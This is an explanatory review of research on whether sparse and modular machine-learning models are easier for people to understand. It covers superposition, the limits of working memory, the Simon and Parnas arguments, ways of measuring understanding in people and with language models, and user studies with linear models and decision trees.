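# Do sparsity and modularity make machine-learning models easier for people to understand?

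## What sparsity and modularity are, and why they might help people understand a model

Machine-learning models are programs whose behavior comes mostly from numbers fitted to data during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Interpretability researchers try to explain how these models reach their outputs, and they often discuss sparsity and modularity. A sparse model has few working pieces or few connections between them. A modular model splits into parts that a person can study one at a time. Many researchers expect both properties to make a model easier to understand, but each term has several meanings, and a model can be sparse or modular in one sense and not in another.

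### One small network

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit has a number called its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights. A weight of zero has the same effect as a missing connection.

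Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network small enough to read in full. It has three inputs, a middle ("hidden") layer of six units, and three outputs, and it returns the absolute value of each input. Apart from some rescaling of the weights, one hidden unit computes ReLU(x) for each input x, another computes ReLU(−x), and the output adds the two. If x is −0.5, the two units hold 0 and 0.5, and the output is 0.5. The network uses 12 of its 36 possible connections. A dense model, in which almost every weight is nonzero, would use nearly all of them.

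| Property | Meaning | In the absolute-value network |
|---|---|---|
| Input sparsity | The model uses few input variables | Absent: it uses all three |
| Activation sparsity | Few internal units are active on any one input | At most three of six hidden units are active at once |
| Weight sparsity | Most weights are exactly zero, so each unit has few connections | 24 of 36 weights are zero |
| Structural modularity | Connections form groups with strong links inside and weak links between them | Three groups with no links between them |
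| Functional modularity | Different parts of the model do different jobs | Each group handles one input |
| Separability | The output combines parts that a person can understand without the others, such as a sum of one-variable functions | Each output depends on one input alone |

A model can have one of these properties without another. Suppose someone rewires the 12 connections so that the first output becomes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₃), the second ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁), and the third ReLU(x₃) + ReLU(−x₂). Every unit has as many connections as before, so weight sparsity is unchanged. But the three isolated groups have joined into one ring, so structural modularity has fallen. The model is still separable, since each output is still a sum of one-variable functions. If instead every hidden unit receives all three inputs, with a large constant subtracted so that its output is rarely above zero, the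 network has activation sparsity without weight sparsity. A model that uses only two of a hundred variables and multiplies them has input sparsity without separability, because the effect of each variable depends on the other.

Structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity. This gap matters most in practice, because people can easily assume that a network wired as separate modules also divides its work between them. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, demonstrated the gap in a toy setup, using networks with two densely connected modules of 25 units each. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. To answer correctly, each module had to recognize its own digit but needed to learn only whether the other digit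 was odd or even. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, was equal to (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)) in these networks, which reaches 0.5 when the modules have no connections between them. Even when Q was above 0.4, which means that fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections between modules existed, the modules specialized only weakly in their own digits. Specialization rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum.

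Conversely, a network can keep two jobs separate even when its individual units mix them. If one unit holds a + b and another holds a − b, neither is devoted to a or to b, but anyone who knows the right combinations can remove a and leave b intact. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such hidden divisions in networks trained on several cognitive tasks. They required a double dissociation, in which removing one part damages one task and spares the other, and removing a second part does the opposite. In networks using the tanh function, assigning individual units to two unrelated tasks gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Allowing a rotation of the activations raised it to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. This is less helpful for understanding such a network than it might seem, because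 the search for the right combinations started from two tasks that the researchers had already named.

### Why few or separate parts should help

Sparsity and modularity might make a model easier to understand because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central capacity of working memory, the store that holds information while a person uses it, at three to five meaningful items in young adults. This number is disputed. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compared a four-unit theory with a seven-unit theory and found that two standard tasks seem to measure the same capacity but give estimates one unit apart, apparently because one task uses up a unit on the operation itself. The dispute hardly matters here, because either figure is far below the 36 weights of the toy network, let alone the billions in a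 large language model.

*How many variables can humans process?* (2005) tested a task closer to reading a model. Participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on the values of the others, so the variables can't be considered one at a time. Accuracy and speed fell from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. These results are good support for separability in particular. A person can read a sum of twenty one-variable curves one curve at a time, keeping a running total, but has to consider all the variables in a five-way interaction together, even though it is much sparser in its inputs.

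Herbert Simon, who studied organizations and human decision-making, gave the general version of the argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). His example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between cubicles within a room insulate poorly. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After some hours, the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After some days, the whole building is at one temperature. Once the temperature is even within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe what happens next.

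Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. A person can therefore ignore most details of how the subparts of one part affect those of another. Simon suspected that analyzing a complex system without this structure may exceed human memory and computation. He also noted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and argued that they are common in nature because evolution can build quickly on stable subassemblies. This explanation may not apply to neural networks, where training adjusts all the weights together.

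Software engineers face the same problem, but they can choose the parts. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas wrote that modular programming is expected to let people study a system one module at a time, but showed that some ways of dividing a program do not allow this. His example is an indexing program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints the results in alphabetical order. One version has a module for each processing step. In the other, each module hides a design decision from the rest. For example, one module hides how lines are stored, and the other modules can only use it to retrieve a particular character of a particular word.

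Dropping the decision to keep all the lines in main memory means changing every module in the step-by-step version, but only one in the version that hides decisions. The step-by-step version also makes modules harder to understand separately. To understand its output module, a programmer has to understand something of three others, because they share tables whose format makes sense only in light of how those modules work. Parnas concluded that this version was comprehensible only as a whole. Parnas called the opinion that the other version avoids this problem a subjective judgment. It was based on experience and had not been tested on readers.

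Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, brought these ideas into statistics as three properties that a designer can build into a model. Sparsity limits the number of nonzero parameters. Simulatability means that a person can work through the model's entire decision process for any input. Modularity means that a person can interpret a meaningful portion of that process independently, which is closest to what the table above calls separability. They discuss sparsity mainly for linear models, where each variable has one weight, so removing a weight removes the variable. In a network with hidden layers, removing one weight does not necessarily remove a variable.

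Their example of simulatability is a list of seven if-then rules, learned from 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, that predicts the risk of a stroke within a year. Their example of modularity is a model of the risk of death from pneumonia, fitted to 14,199 patients with 46 variables each. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is the outcome, g is a fixed function that rescales its expected value, each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a heatmap for a pair. Reading the parts separately, researchers noticed that the model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The reason was that hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively. Used to decide whom to admit, the model would have sent those patients to the back of the line.

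In the asthma case, a person caught a serious flaw by reading one part of a model. The case includes no comparison with a dense model, so we cannot tell how much the separable form contributed. Murdoch and colleagues rank modular models as harder to understand than sparse or simulatable ones. Upadhya and Cohen (2024) add in *NeurCAM* that a model often has to be both sparse and modular before anyone can simulate it.

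### Superposition

For neural networks, there is a more specific reason to hope sparsity will help. Explaining a network unit by unit works only if each unit has its own meaning, and many do not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how one unit may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent several.

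Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a small network to store five features (properties of the input) in two dimensions and then recover them. A "sparse" feature here is one that is rarely present in the data, which is yet another sense of the word. When all five features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

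Storing features this way makes them interfere with each other. Neighboring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully present, a readout along its neighbor's direction gives about 0.31 instead of zero. The more distant corners give about −0.81, which a ReLU removes. If features rarely occur together, the network loses little by tolerating or filtering these errors. Spaces with many dimensions can hold far more features per dimension with little interference, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

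Networks can also compute in superposition. Without it, computing an input's absolute value takes two hidden units, so 40 units could handle 20 inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden units to do this for 100 inputs. Each unit handled a single input when the inputs were usually nonzero, but every unit was highly polysemantic when each input was nonzero only one time in a thousand.

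Units are hard to interpret in the intermediate cases. Many of them had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. A person who examined only the inputs that activate such a unit most strongly would see one clear concept and miss the secondary features. The weights between units are also hard to interpret, since a connection between two units that each mean several things has no single interpretation.

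It is less certain how much of the polysemanticity in large models comes from superposition. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalize from their toy networks, and *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) notes a rival explanation, that polysemantic units arise incidentally from noise and regularization during training. If superposition does cause much of the polysemanticity, pressure toward sparsity might reduce it. In the toy networks, penalizing total hidden activation removed superposition but worsened performance.

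### Where the complexity may go

The main reason for doubt is that a task may need a certain amount of complexity, so that simplifying one aspect of the model only moves the complexity elsewhere. Superposition is an example. Elhage and colleagues expect a network that uses it to perform like a considerably larger network with one concept per unit. Requiring one concept per unit may therefore leave people with many more units to read.

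Separable models have the same difficulty. A model with 46 variables, like the one for pneumonia, has 46 possible curves but 1,035 possible pairs. Even though each pair's heatmap might be readable, no one would read a thousand of them. Upadhya and Cohen designed their method to cap the number of curves and pairs because of this growth.

Complexity can also be hidden inside the parts. One way people get around the limits of working memory is by recoding several things as one, which psychologists call "chunking". *Planning Following Stroke* points out that a driver who reads speed off a dial handles one variable instead of three, but loses sight of how speed depends on distance and time. A diagram of a network as five labeled boxes similarly leaves out how each box works. It may be enough for finding which box failed, but of little use for predicting what a box will do on an unfamiliar input.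 Complexity can also lie in the interfaces between parts. The modules in Parnas's step-by-step program were few and small, but a programmer still could not understand one without the others.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questioned whether the models people usually call interpretable deserve the name. If transparency means that a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time, then a model's size matters more than its type. A linear model with a great many variables, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could then be less transparent than a compact neural network. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, and Lipton allowed that estimates might differ by several orders of magnitude, but human cognition limits the range. A decision tree can also be enormous while the path that any one case takes through it stays short, so a person can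 easily follow a single prediction without being able to understand the whole tree.

Lipton also questioned whether the parts of a simple model mean what they seem to mean. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. This counts against input sparsity as an aid to understanding, because removing variables can change what the remaining ones seem to mean. Murdoch and colleagues similarly warned against interpreting a sparse set of weights that changes when the data change slightly.

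Lipton's arguments are conceptual, and he did not test them with readers. They don't contradict the more modest claim that, of two models of the same type and accuracy, the one with fewer parts is easier to follow. But they do rule out judging a model by its type or by counting only one kind of part.

### Three different claims

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three claims as one.

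The first is that *the structure is simpler*. A researcher can establish this by examining the model, either counting its nonzero weights or measuring how strongly its connections cluster.

Another possible benefit is that *the explanation is shorter*, but a model's structure doesn't determine how briefly it can be explained. A network that averages a thousand inputs has a thousand nonzero weights, yet the word "average" explains it completely. Setting 99 percent of a billion weights to zero still leaves ten million, possibly in no pattern that anyone could summarize. The same caution applies to weight-sparse transformers, which are language models whose training forces most weights to zero. Simon illustrated how patterns shorten a description with an array of 64 letters that a person can write down in 35 symbols by naming its repeated blocks. Parnas's two programs could even have been identical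 as runnable code, though one description was far easier to work with than the other.

The last claim is that *people understand more*. A short explanation may omit the relation a reader needs, use concepts the reader doesn't know, or describe the model incorrectly. Evidence for this claim has to come from people doing something with the model, such as predicting its output on new inputs, rather than from a weight count or a short description.

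## Choosing a measure of understanding and a fair comparison

Researchers test whether people understand a model by giving them a task to do with it, and what the result means depends largely on the task. Six tasks are common. People can pass any of them without understanding the model, so a tester has to know which shortcuts to block.

| Task | What success suggests | How to succeed without understanding |
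|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a new input | The person can run the model or has a working rule for it | Guess from knowledge of the subject, or do the arithmetic mechanically |
| Predict the output after a change to the input | The person knows what matters near that case | Assume that small changes make no difference |
| Detect errors | The person can tell when to overrule the model | Know the right answer already, or distrust every output |
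| Pick the image that activates a unit | The person sees what the unit's strongest images share | Match images by color or general look |
| Describe a unit | The person can put a pattern into words | Write something vague, or cover only the strongest examples |
| Rate clarity | The person finds the explanation clear | Prefer a fluent explanation that is wrong |

A less common task is interactive reconstruction, in which people adjust a model's internal dimensions until its output matches a target.

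Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave both prediction tasks to 1,000 people, using decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. For the regressions and networks, participants filled in a worksheet by multiplying each input by a printed weight, adding up the products and following a rule to turn the total into a yes or no. Someone with a calculator can do this without knowing which inputs matter. Slack and colleagues treat the tasks as a minimum, so a model fails if people can't do them, but passing is only weak evidence that people understand the model.

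The question about a changed input was harder to answer mechanically. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The change flipped the model's answer in half of the cases, so anyone who always repeated the earlier answer would have scored 50 percent.

Guessing from general knowledge needs a different remedy, which is to test some people without the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

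P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people predict a loan model's output correctly 80 percent of the time with an explanation and 75 percent without it, the explanation improves their accuracy by five percentage points. The paper defines usefulness for debugging in the same way, but counts fixed errors instead of correct predictions. For descriptions, it uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure whether different people interpret an explanation alike. But people can agree on a wrong interpretation, so someone still has to check the description against the model.

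Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim ranked evaluations in 2017 by how close they come to real use. As Slack and colleagues summarize the ranking, the best evidence comes from people using a method in its actual setting (application-grounded evaluation). For example, a defense attorney might check a client's computed risk score. The second level uses people doing a simplified or artificial task (human-grounded evaluation). The third uses proxies that involve no people, such as a count of nonzero weights (functionally grounded evaluation). Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that researchers should check a proxy against human behavior before relying on it. The experiments in the rest of this section belong to the lower two levels.

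### The forced-choice test for single units

Worksheets are impractical for a network with millions of weights, so researchers often test people on one unit at a time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this approach on nine image classifiers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. For each unit, they searched ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, for the images that activate it most and least. The participant saw nine strongly activating images and nine weakly activating ones, then had to pick the strongly activating image from a new pair, one from each extreme. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. In a second version, an optimizer generated the 18 reference images to raise or lower the unit's activation.

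They tested 84 randomly chosen units in each model, with 30 people per unit. Each person completed 40 real trials and five obvious ones included to catch inattention. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With natural reference images, participants answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of one million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic images helped less than natural ones for every model the researchers tested them on.

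The 80 percent figure overstates how well participants understood the units. When Zimmermann and colleagues used the two middle images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones, accuracy dropped sharply in both models they retested, and it fell close to chance with synthetic references. Participants had learned to recognize a unit's most extreme images, which is much less than knowing what the unit does. Elhage and colleagues' toy units would lead us to expect this weakness, because the units' secondary features don't show up in their strongest examples.

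The researchers also checked whether units that are active on fewer images are easier to interpret, and found no meaningful relation. This is evidence against a simple version of the case for activation sparsity, although they compared units within ordinary models and didn't test a model trained to be sparse.

Later work suggests that the task partly measures how alike a unit's images look. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a fixed rule. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two middle images, and E⁺ and E⁻ the strongly and weakly activating reference sets. The rule's probability of choosing correctly is

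p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

Here s is the average visual similarity between an image and a set, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to 5 percent of the human data. Across units, the rule's scores correlated with human scores at 0.80, and noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The rule also identified in advance units that 236 new participants found especially easy or hard.

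A rule that only compares images can therefore reproduce the human results almost as well as the data allow. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its units respond to color. A high score on this test shows that the images that activate a unit most strongly have a recognizable look, which may have little to do with what the unit does in the network.

How interpretable a network appears can also depend on whether people judge its individual units or directions learned from its activations. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in three experiments with 481 people, using the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. The directions came from dictionary learning, which rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of entries from a learned list. People recognized and generalized a common pattern more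 reliably for the dictionary entries, especially in deeper layers. ResNet50 came out as more interpretable than VGG16 only when people judged dictionary entries. An earlier exploratory test of the picture-comparing rule on vision models showed no systematic difference between a layer's own units and two kinds of learned dictionary. The studies may have differed in other ways, but a rule that agrees well with people across units could still miss a difference between methods.

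Testing single units can bias a comparison of sparse and dense models. If the dense model stores its concepts in combinations of units, the test will make it look less understandable than it is, and the sparse model will score better partly because the test suits it.

### Automated interpretability scores

For language models, researchers mostly replace the participants with other language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe its steps:

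1. Run the model under study on 50,000 pieces of text and find the 20 that activate a unit most strongly.
2. Show these texts, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), to a second language model, which writes a short description of what the unit responds to.
3. Give only the description and some new text to another language model, which predicts the unit's activation at each token.
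4. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This is the unit's score.

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues applied this to all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, using GPT-4 to write and test the descriptions. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000 reached 0.8.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made scoring cheaper by turning it into yes-or-no questions. They applied it to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature is described as "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In *detection* scoring, a language model reads the description and several sentences, then judges which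 sentences activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each sentence are marked, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Scores from tests built in different ways aren't comparable. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, tests each feature on 14 texts: ten chosen at random, two that activate it most, and two sampled according to activation strength. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right on 10 of 14, or 71 percent. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, the same judge gets 50 percent. A score of 75 percent is therefore barely better than that judge's on the first test but well above it on the second.

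Two studies compared these scores with human judgments. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 pieces of text. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for the original simulation method and 0.59 for detection. Two methods that need less computation did much worse, at 0.34 and 0.32. In *C2R* (2026), three people repeated the whole procedure on 30 features. A language model matched 97.3 percent of their individual predictions, but the scores calculated from the model's predictions and from theirs correlated at only 0.74. The correlation is probably more informative, because matching single predictions is easy if most texts leave a feature inactive.

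Studies of plausibility or clarity ratings also report good agreement between automated and human judgments. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged 40 explanations without seeing the automated scores, and the scores matched each researcher's pass-or-fail decisions more than 92 percent of the time. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings of 100 features by GPT-4o and by people mostly differed by less than two points, a lenient standard on a five-point scale.

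This evidence supports using automated scores to rank descriptions roughly. It gives weaker support for treating them as measures of human understanding, because most of the raters judged whether a description fitted some text, and none had to use it to predict or correct the model's output. A high score may also reflect a description that a language model can use but a person can't. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that automated and human scores correlated for vision features, but the language model outperformed people at both writing descriptions and predicting activations.

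Descriptions can also score well and be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons by checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. Intervening on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they played the causal role described. Human studies, too, have often tested descriptions only on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead has crowd workers rate a description against a sample of all inputs, and cuts the cost about thirtyfold by choosing the most informative ones.

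A scorer can even do well without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model features. The code that built the tests had put more marks on the inactive examples (3.6 on average) than on the active ones (1.9). A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given how many the inactive examples had, reached 96.9 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models. When Chen removed this cue, the one original scorer that could be rerun scored almost the same, so it probably hadn't relied on the cue. Chen also did not find that published rankings were wrong. But a score is evidence about a description only if it beats every such rule and falls sharply when the description is replaced with another unit's.

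### Matching the models

Even a perfect measure of understanding can't show that sparsity helped if the sparse and dense models differ in other ways. A matched comparison uses two models that are alike in accuracy, loss (the error that training minimizes) or training, and differ only in the structure being tested. Each kind of matching rules out a different alternative explanation for the result.

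Comparing models at *equal loss* rules out the possibility that the sparse model is easier to understand only because it has learned less. This is a real concern because one network's score under the picture-comparing rule peaked after the first pass through the training data, then fell as its accuracy rose.

Comparing layers of equal width rules out the possibility that the gain comes from having more units, which would reduce the need for superposition. Wider layers did tend to score higher under the same rule.

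In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used both controls with small language models trained on children's stories. Each sparse layer in their sparse model has 8,192 units, of which at most eight can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random units and used each description to predict which of 20 new texts activated the unit, as half of them did. The sparse model scored 0.866. A dense model with equal loss, which needed only 1,024 units per layer, scored 0.605, and a dense model of equal width scored 0.667. Width therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the 0.261 gap between the sparse model and the dense model with equal loss. Neither dense model matches the sparse one in both loss and width, since the wide one has lower loss. No people took part, so the scores show only how well a language model could use the descriptions.

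Requiring two models to make identical predictions is stricter than requiring equal loss. Two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, and people will find it easier to predict the one whose answers fit their expectations. Slack and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using artificial data so simple that every model got every test case right, so the models gave the same answers on those cases. Because the data were artificial, participants also had no knowledge of the subject to draw on.

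Researchers can make a model sparse by deleting some of its weights (pruning) and then training it further to recover its accuracy (finetuning). The finetuning might itself make the model easier to understand, so the dense model should get the same amount, as it did in one comparison of pruned vision transformers.

*Shuffled weights* test whether the arrangement of the connections matters. The researcher keeps the number and values of the nonzero weights but moves them to random positions. If the score stays the same, either any network with that many connections would have done as well, or the measure finds patterns in noise. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows why this control is needed. Its new method for reading weights raised interpretability scores, but it also raised them for random matrices, so a comparison without that baseline would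 have greatly exaggerated the improvement. Chen cites two 2026 studies in which sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well with random transformers or random feature directions as with trained ones. But a shuffled network can no longer do its task, so this control can't replace a comparison with a dense model of equal loss.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that people correctly predict a dense model's output 50 percent of the time and a sparse model's 60 percent. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference (80 percent power), using a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no difference. The usual approximation for the number of answers in each group is

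n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5 percent level and 80 percent power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the researcher needs about 390 independent answers per group. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

Ten people who give 39 answers each don't provide 390 independent answers, because someone who is good at the task will tend to be right repeatedly. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the number of answers needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.05, where m is the number of answers per person. With 40 answers each, the factor is 2.95, so the researcher needs about 1,150 answers per group instead of 390, which takes 29 people.

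Answers about the same unit are not independent either. Before their forced-choice study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel calculated that they would need 86 units per model to detect a ten-point difference between two models, under stricter error limits than in the example above. They aimed for 30 answers per unit. But more participants can't make up for too few networks. If a researcher trains one sparse and one dense model, every answer concerns that single pair, and the difference between them may be partly due to chance differences between the two training runs.

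## Testing whether people understand models with fewer parts better

If sparsity helps people understand models, then when two models do the same job, people should understand the one with fewer parts better. Researchers have tested this mostly on models small enough to print on a page, such as linear formulas, decision trees and sets of rules. Whether having fewer parts helps depends heavily on what people have to do with the model.

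### Two variables or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model used either two of these (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw the model as a black box.

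The two models were unusually well matched. The researchers fitted the two-variable model first, then kept its coefficients in the eight-variable model and fitted only the other six. Both models explained 82 percent of the variation in prices. With one exception, they used only apartments for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Participants in all four groups therefore got the same advice, and any difference in their behavior had to come from how the model was presented.

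In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. The researchers computed two main measures:

simulation error = |m − uₘ|

deviation = |m − uₐ|

where m is the model's prediction, uₘ is the participant's guess at that prediction, and uₐ is the participant's own estimate of the price.

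People who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model had the lowest simulation error of the four groups, by a margin about twelve times its standard error. This is strong evidence that people predict a model's output better when its formula is short and visible. People who saw the coefficients of the eight-variable model had the highest simulation error. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and they compared this group with the other three combined, including the best one, so this is weaker evidence that showing eight coefficients is worse than showing none.

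Despite this advantage, participants did not follow the visible two-variable model more closely. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it, but they deviated from it by about the same amount as they did with the eight-variable black box (p = 0.5). The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a smaller benefit is still possible. Participants reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-variable model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

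### Noticing the model's mistakes

The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice the model's errors. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. A participant who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a price well below the model's.

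People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was the only case where the two models' predictions differed. People who saw the coefficients made larger errors in estimating its actual price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people with one, although having a model helped on ordinary apartments.

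Showing people the model's coefficients made them worse at detecting its errors. Using two variables instead of eight had no strong effect on error detection, so the finding isn't evidence that sparse models make people either more careless or more alert.

The second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. The results for simulation, deviation and the three-bathroom apartment were the same, but the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

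The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a different measure of how much people follow a model:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction and u₂ is the estimate afterwards. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the visible two-variable model and the eight-variable black box did not differ significantly. But this time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

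The main change was that participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned there was a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons why this might matter. One was information overload, in which a display full of numbers draws attention away from the apartment itself. The other was anchoring, since people in the earlier experiments who could simulate the model well had just written down its inflated price and may have stayed close to it.

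The fourth experiment tested these explanations on 800 people, using only the two-variable model. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half saw a red message above the unusual apartments that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less, for the original three-bathroom apartment and for an even stranger one of 350 square feet. With the message, the difference was no longer significant for either apartment (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

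The harm appeared even when people didn't guess the model's prediction, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for information overload is more indirect. The message would have helped anyone who had missed the odd layout for any reason, and it practically told people to adjust their estimates. Overload also seems a little strange as an explanation when the model had only two coefficients.

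An early pilot suggests another explanation, that people who have adopted a model's rule may find it harder to see where the rule fails. In the pilot, people who had seen the coefficients of the two-variable model gave first estimates closer to its predictions than other people did, even before seeing them. They had apparently learned the formula and begun to price apartments with it. None of the four experiments tested this explanation.

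The participants were laypeople using one kind of model for one task. People with the two-variable model also knew six facts that the model didn't use, and may have thought it too crude. The eight-variable model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which may have looked like a mistake. Either problem could have hidden a benefit of simplicity.

### Fewer steps to carry out

The apartment experiments compared two sizes of one kind of model. Slack and colleagues compared a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units, and counted the steps each required. They analyzed answers from 930 people who worked with all three models, passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

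| Model | Correct output, of 930 | Correct output after a change to the input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would give about 50 percent in the first two columns. On the changed inputs, people did no better than chance with the neural network. In the first column, the regression and the network did not differ significantly, so people could carry out the network's arithmetic about as well as the regression's. But they were worse at predicting how a change to the input would affect the network's output.

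Besides their size, the decision trees had the advantage that people followed the branches of a diagram instead of filling in a worksheet. To measure size more directly, Slack and colleagues counted the arithmetic and comparison operations a computer performs when it runs each model on a given input. In one of their trees, an input that passes through five levels takes 17 operations, and one that passes through ten takes 32.

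People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. Slack and colleagues also report in their abstract that accuracy fell with more operations, but the trend was clear only for decision trees. The regressions and networks covered small ranges of operation counts that did not overlap, so the data can't separate the effect of a model's size from that of its type. The result for trees fits Lipton's point that the length of the path, rather than the size of the tree, makes a single prediction hard to follow.

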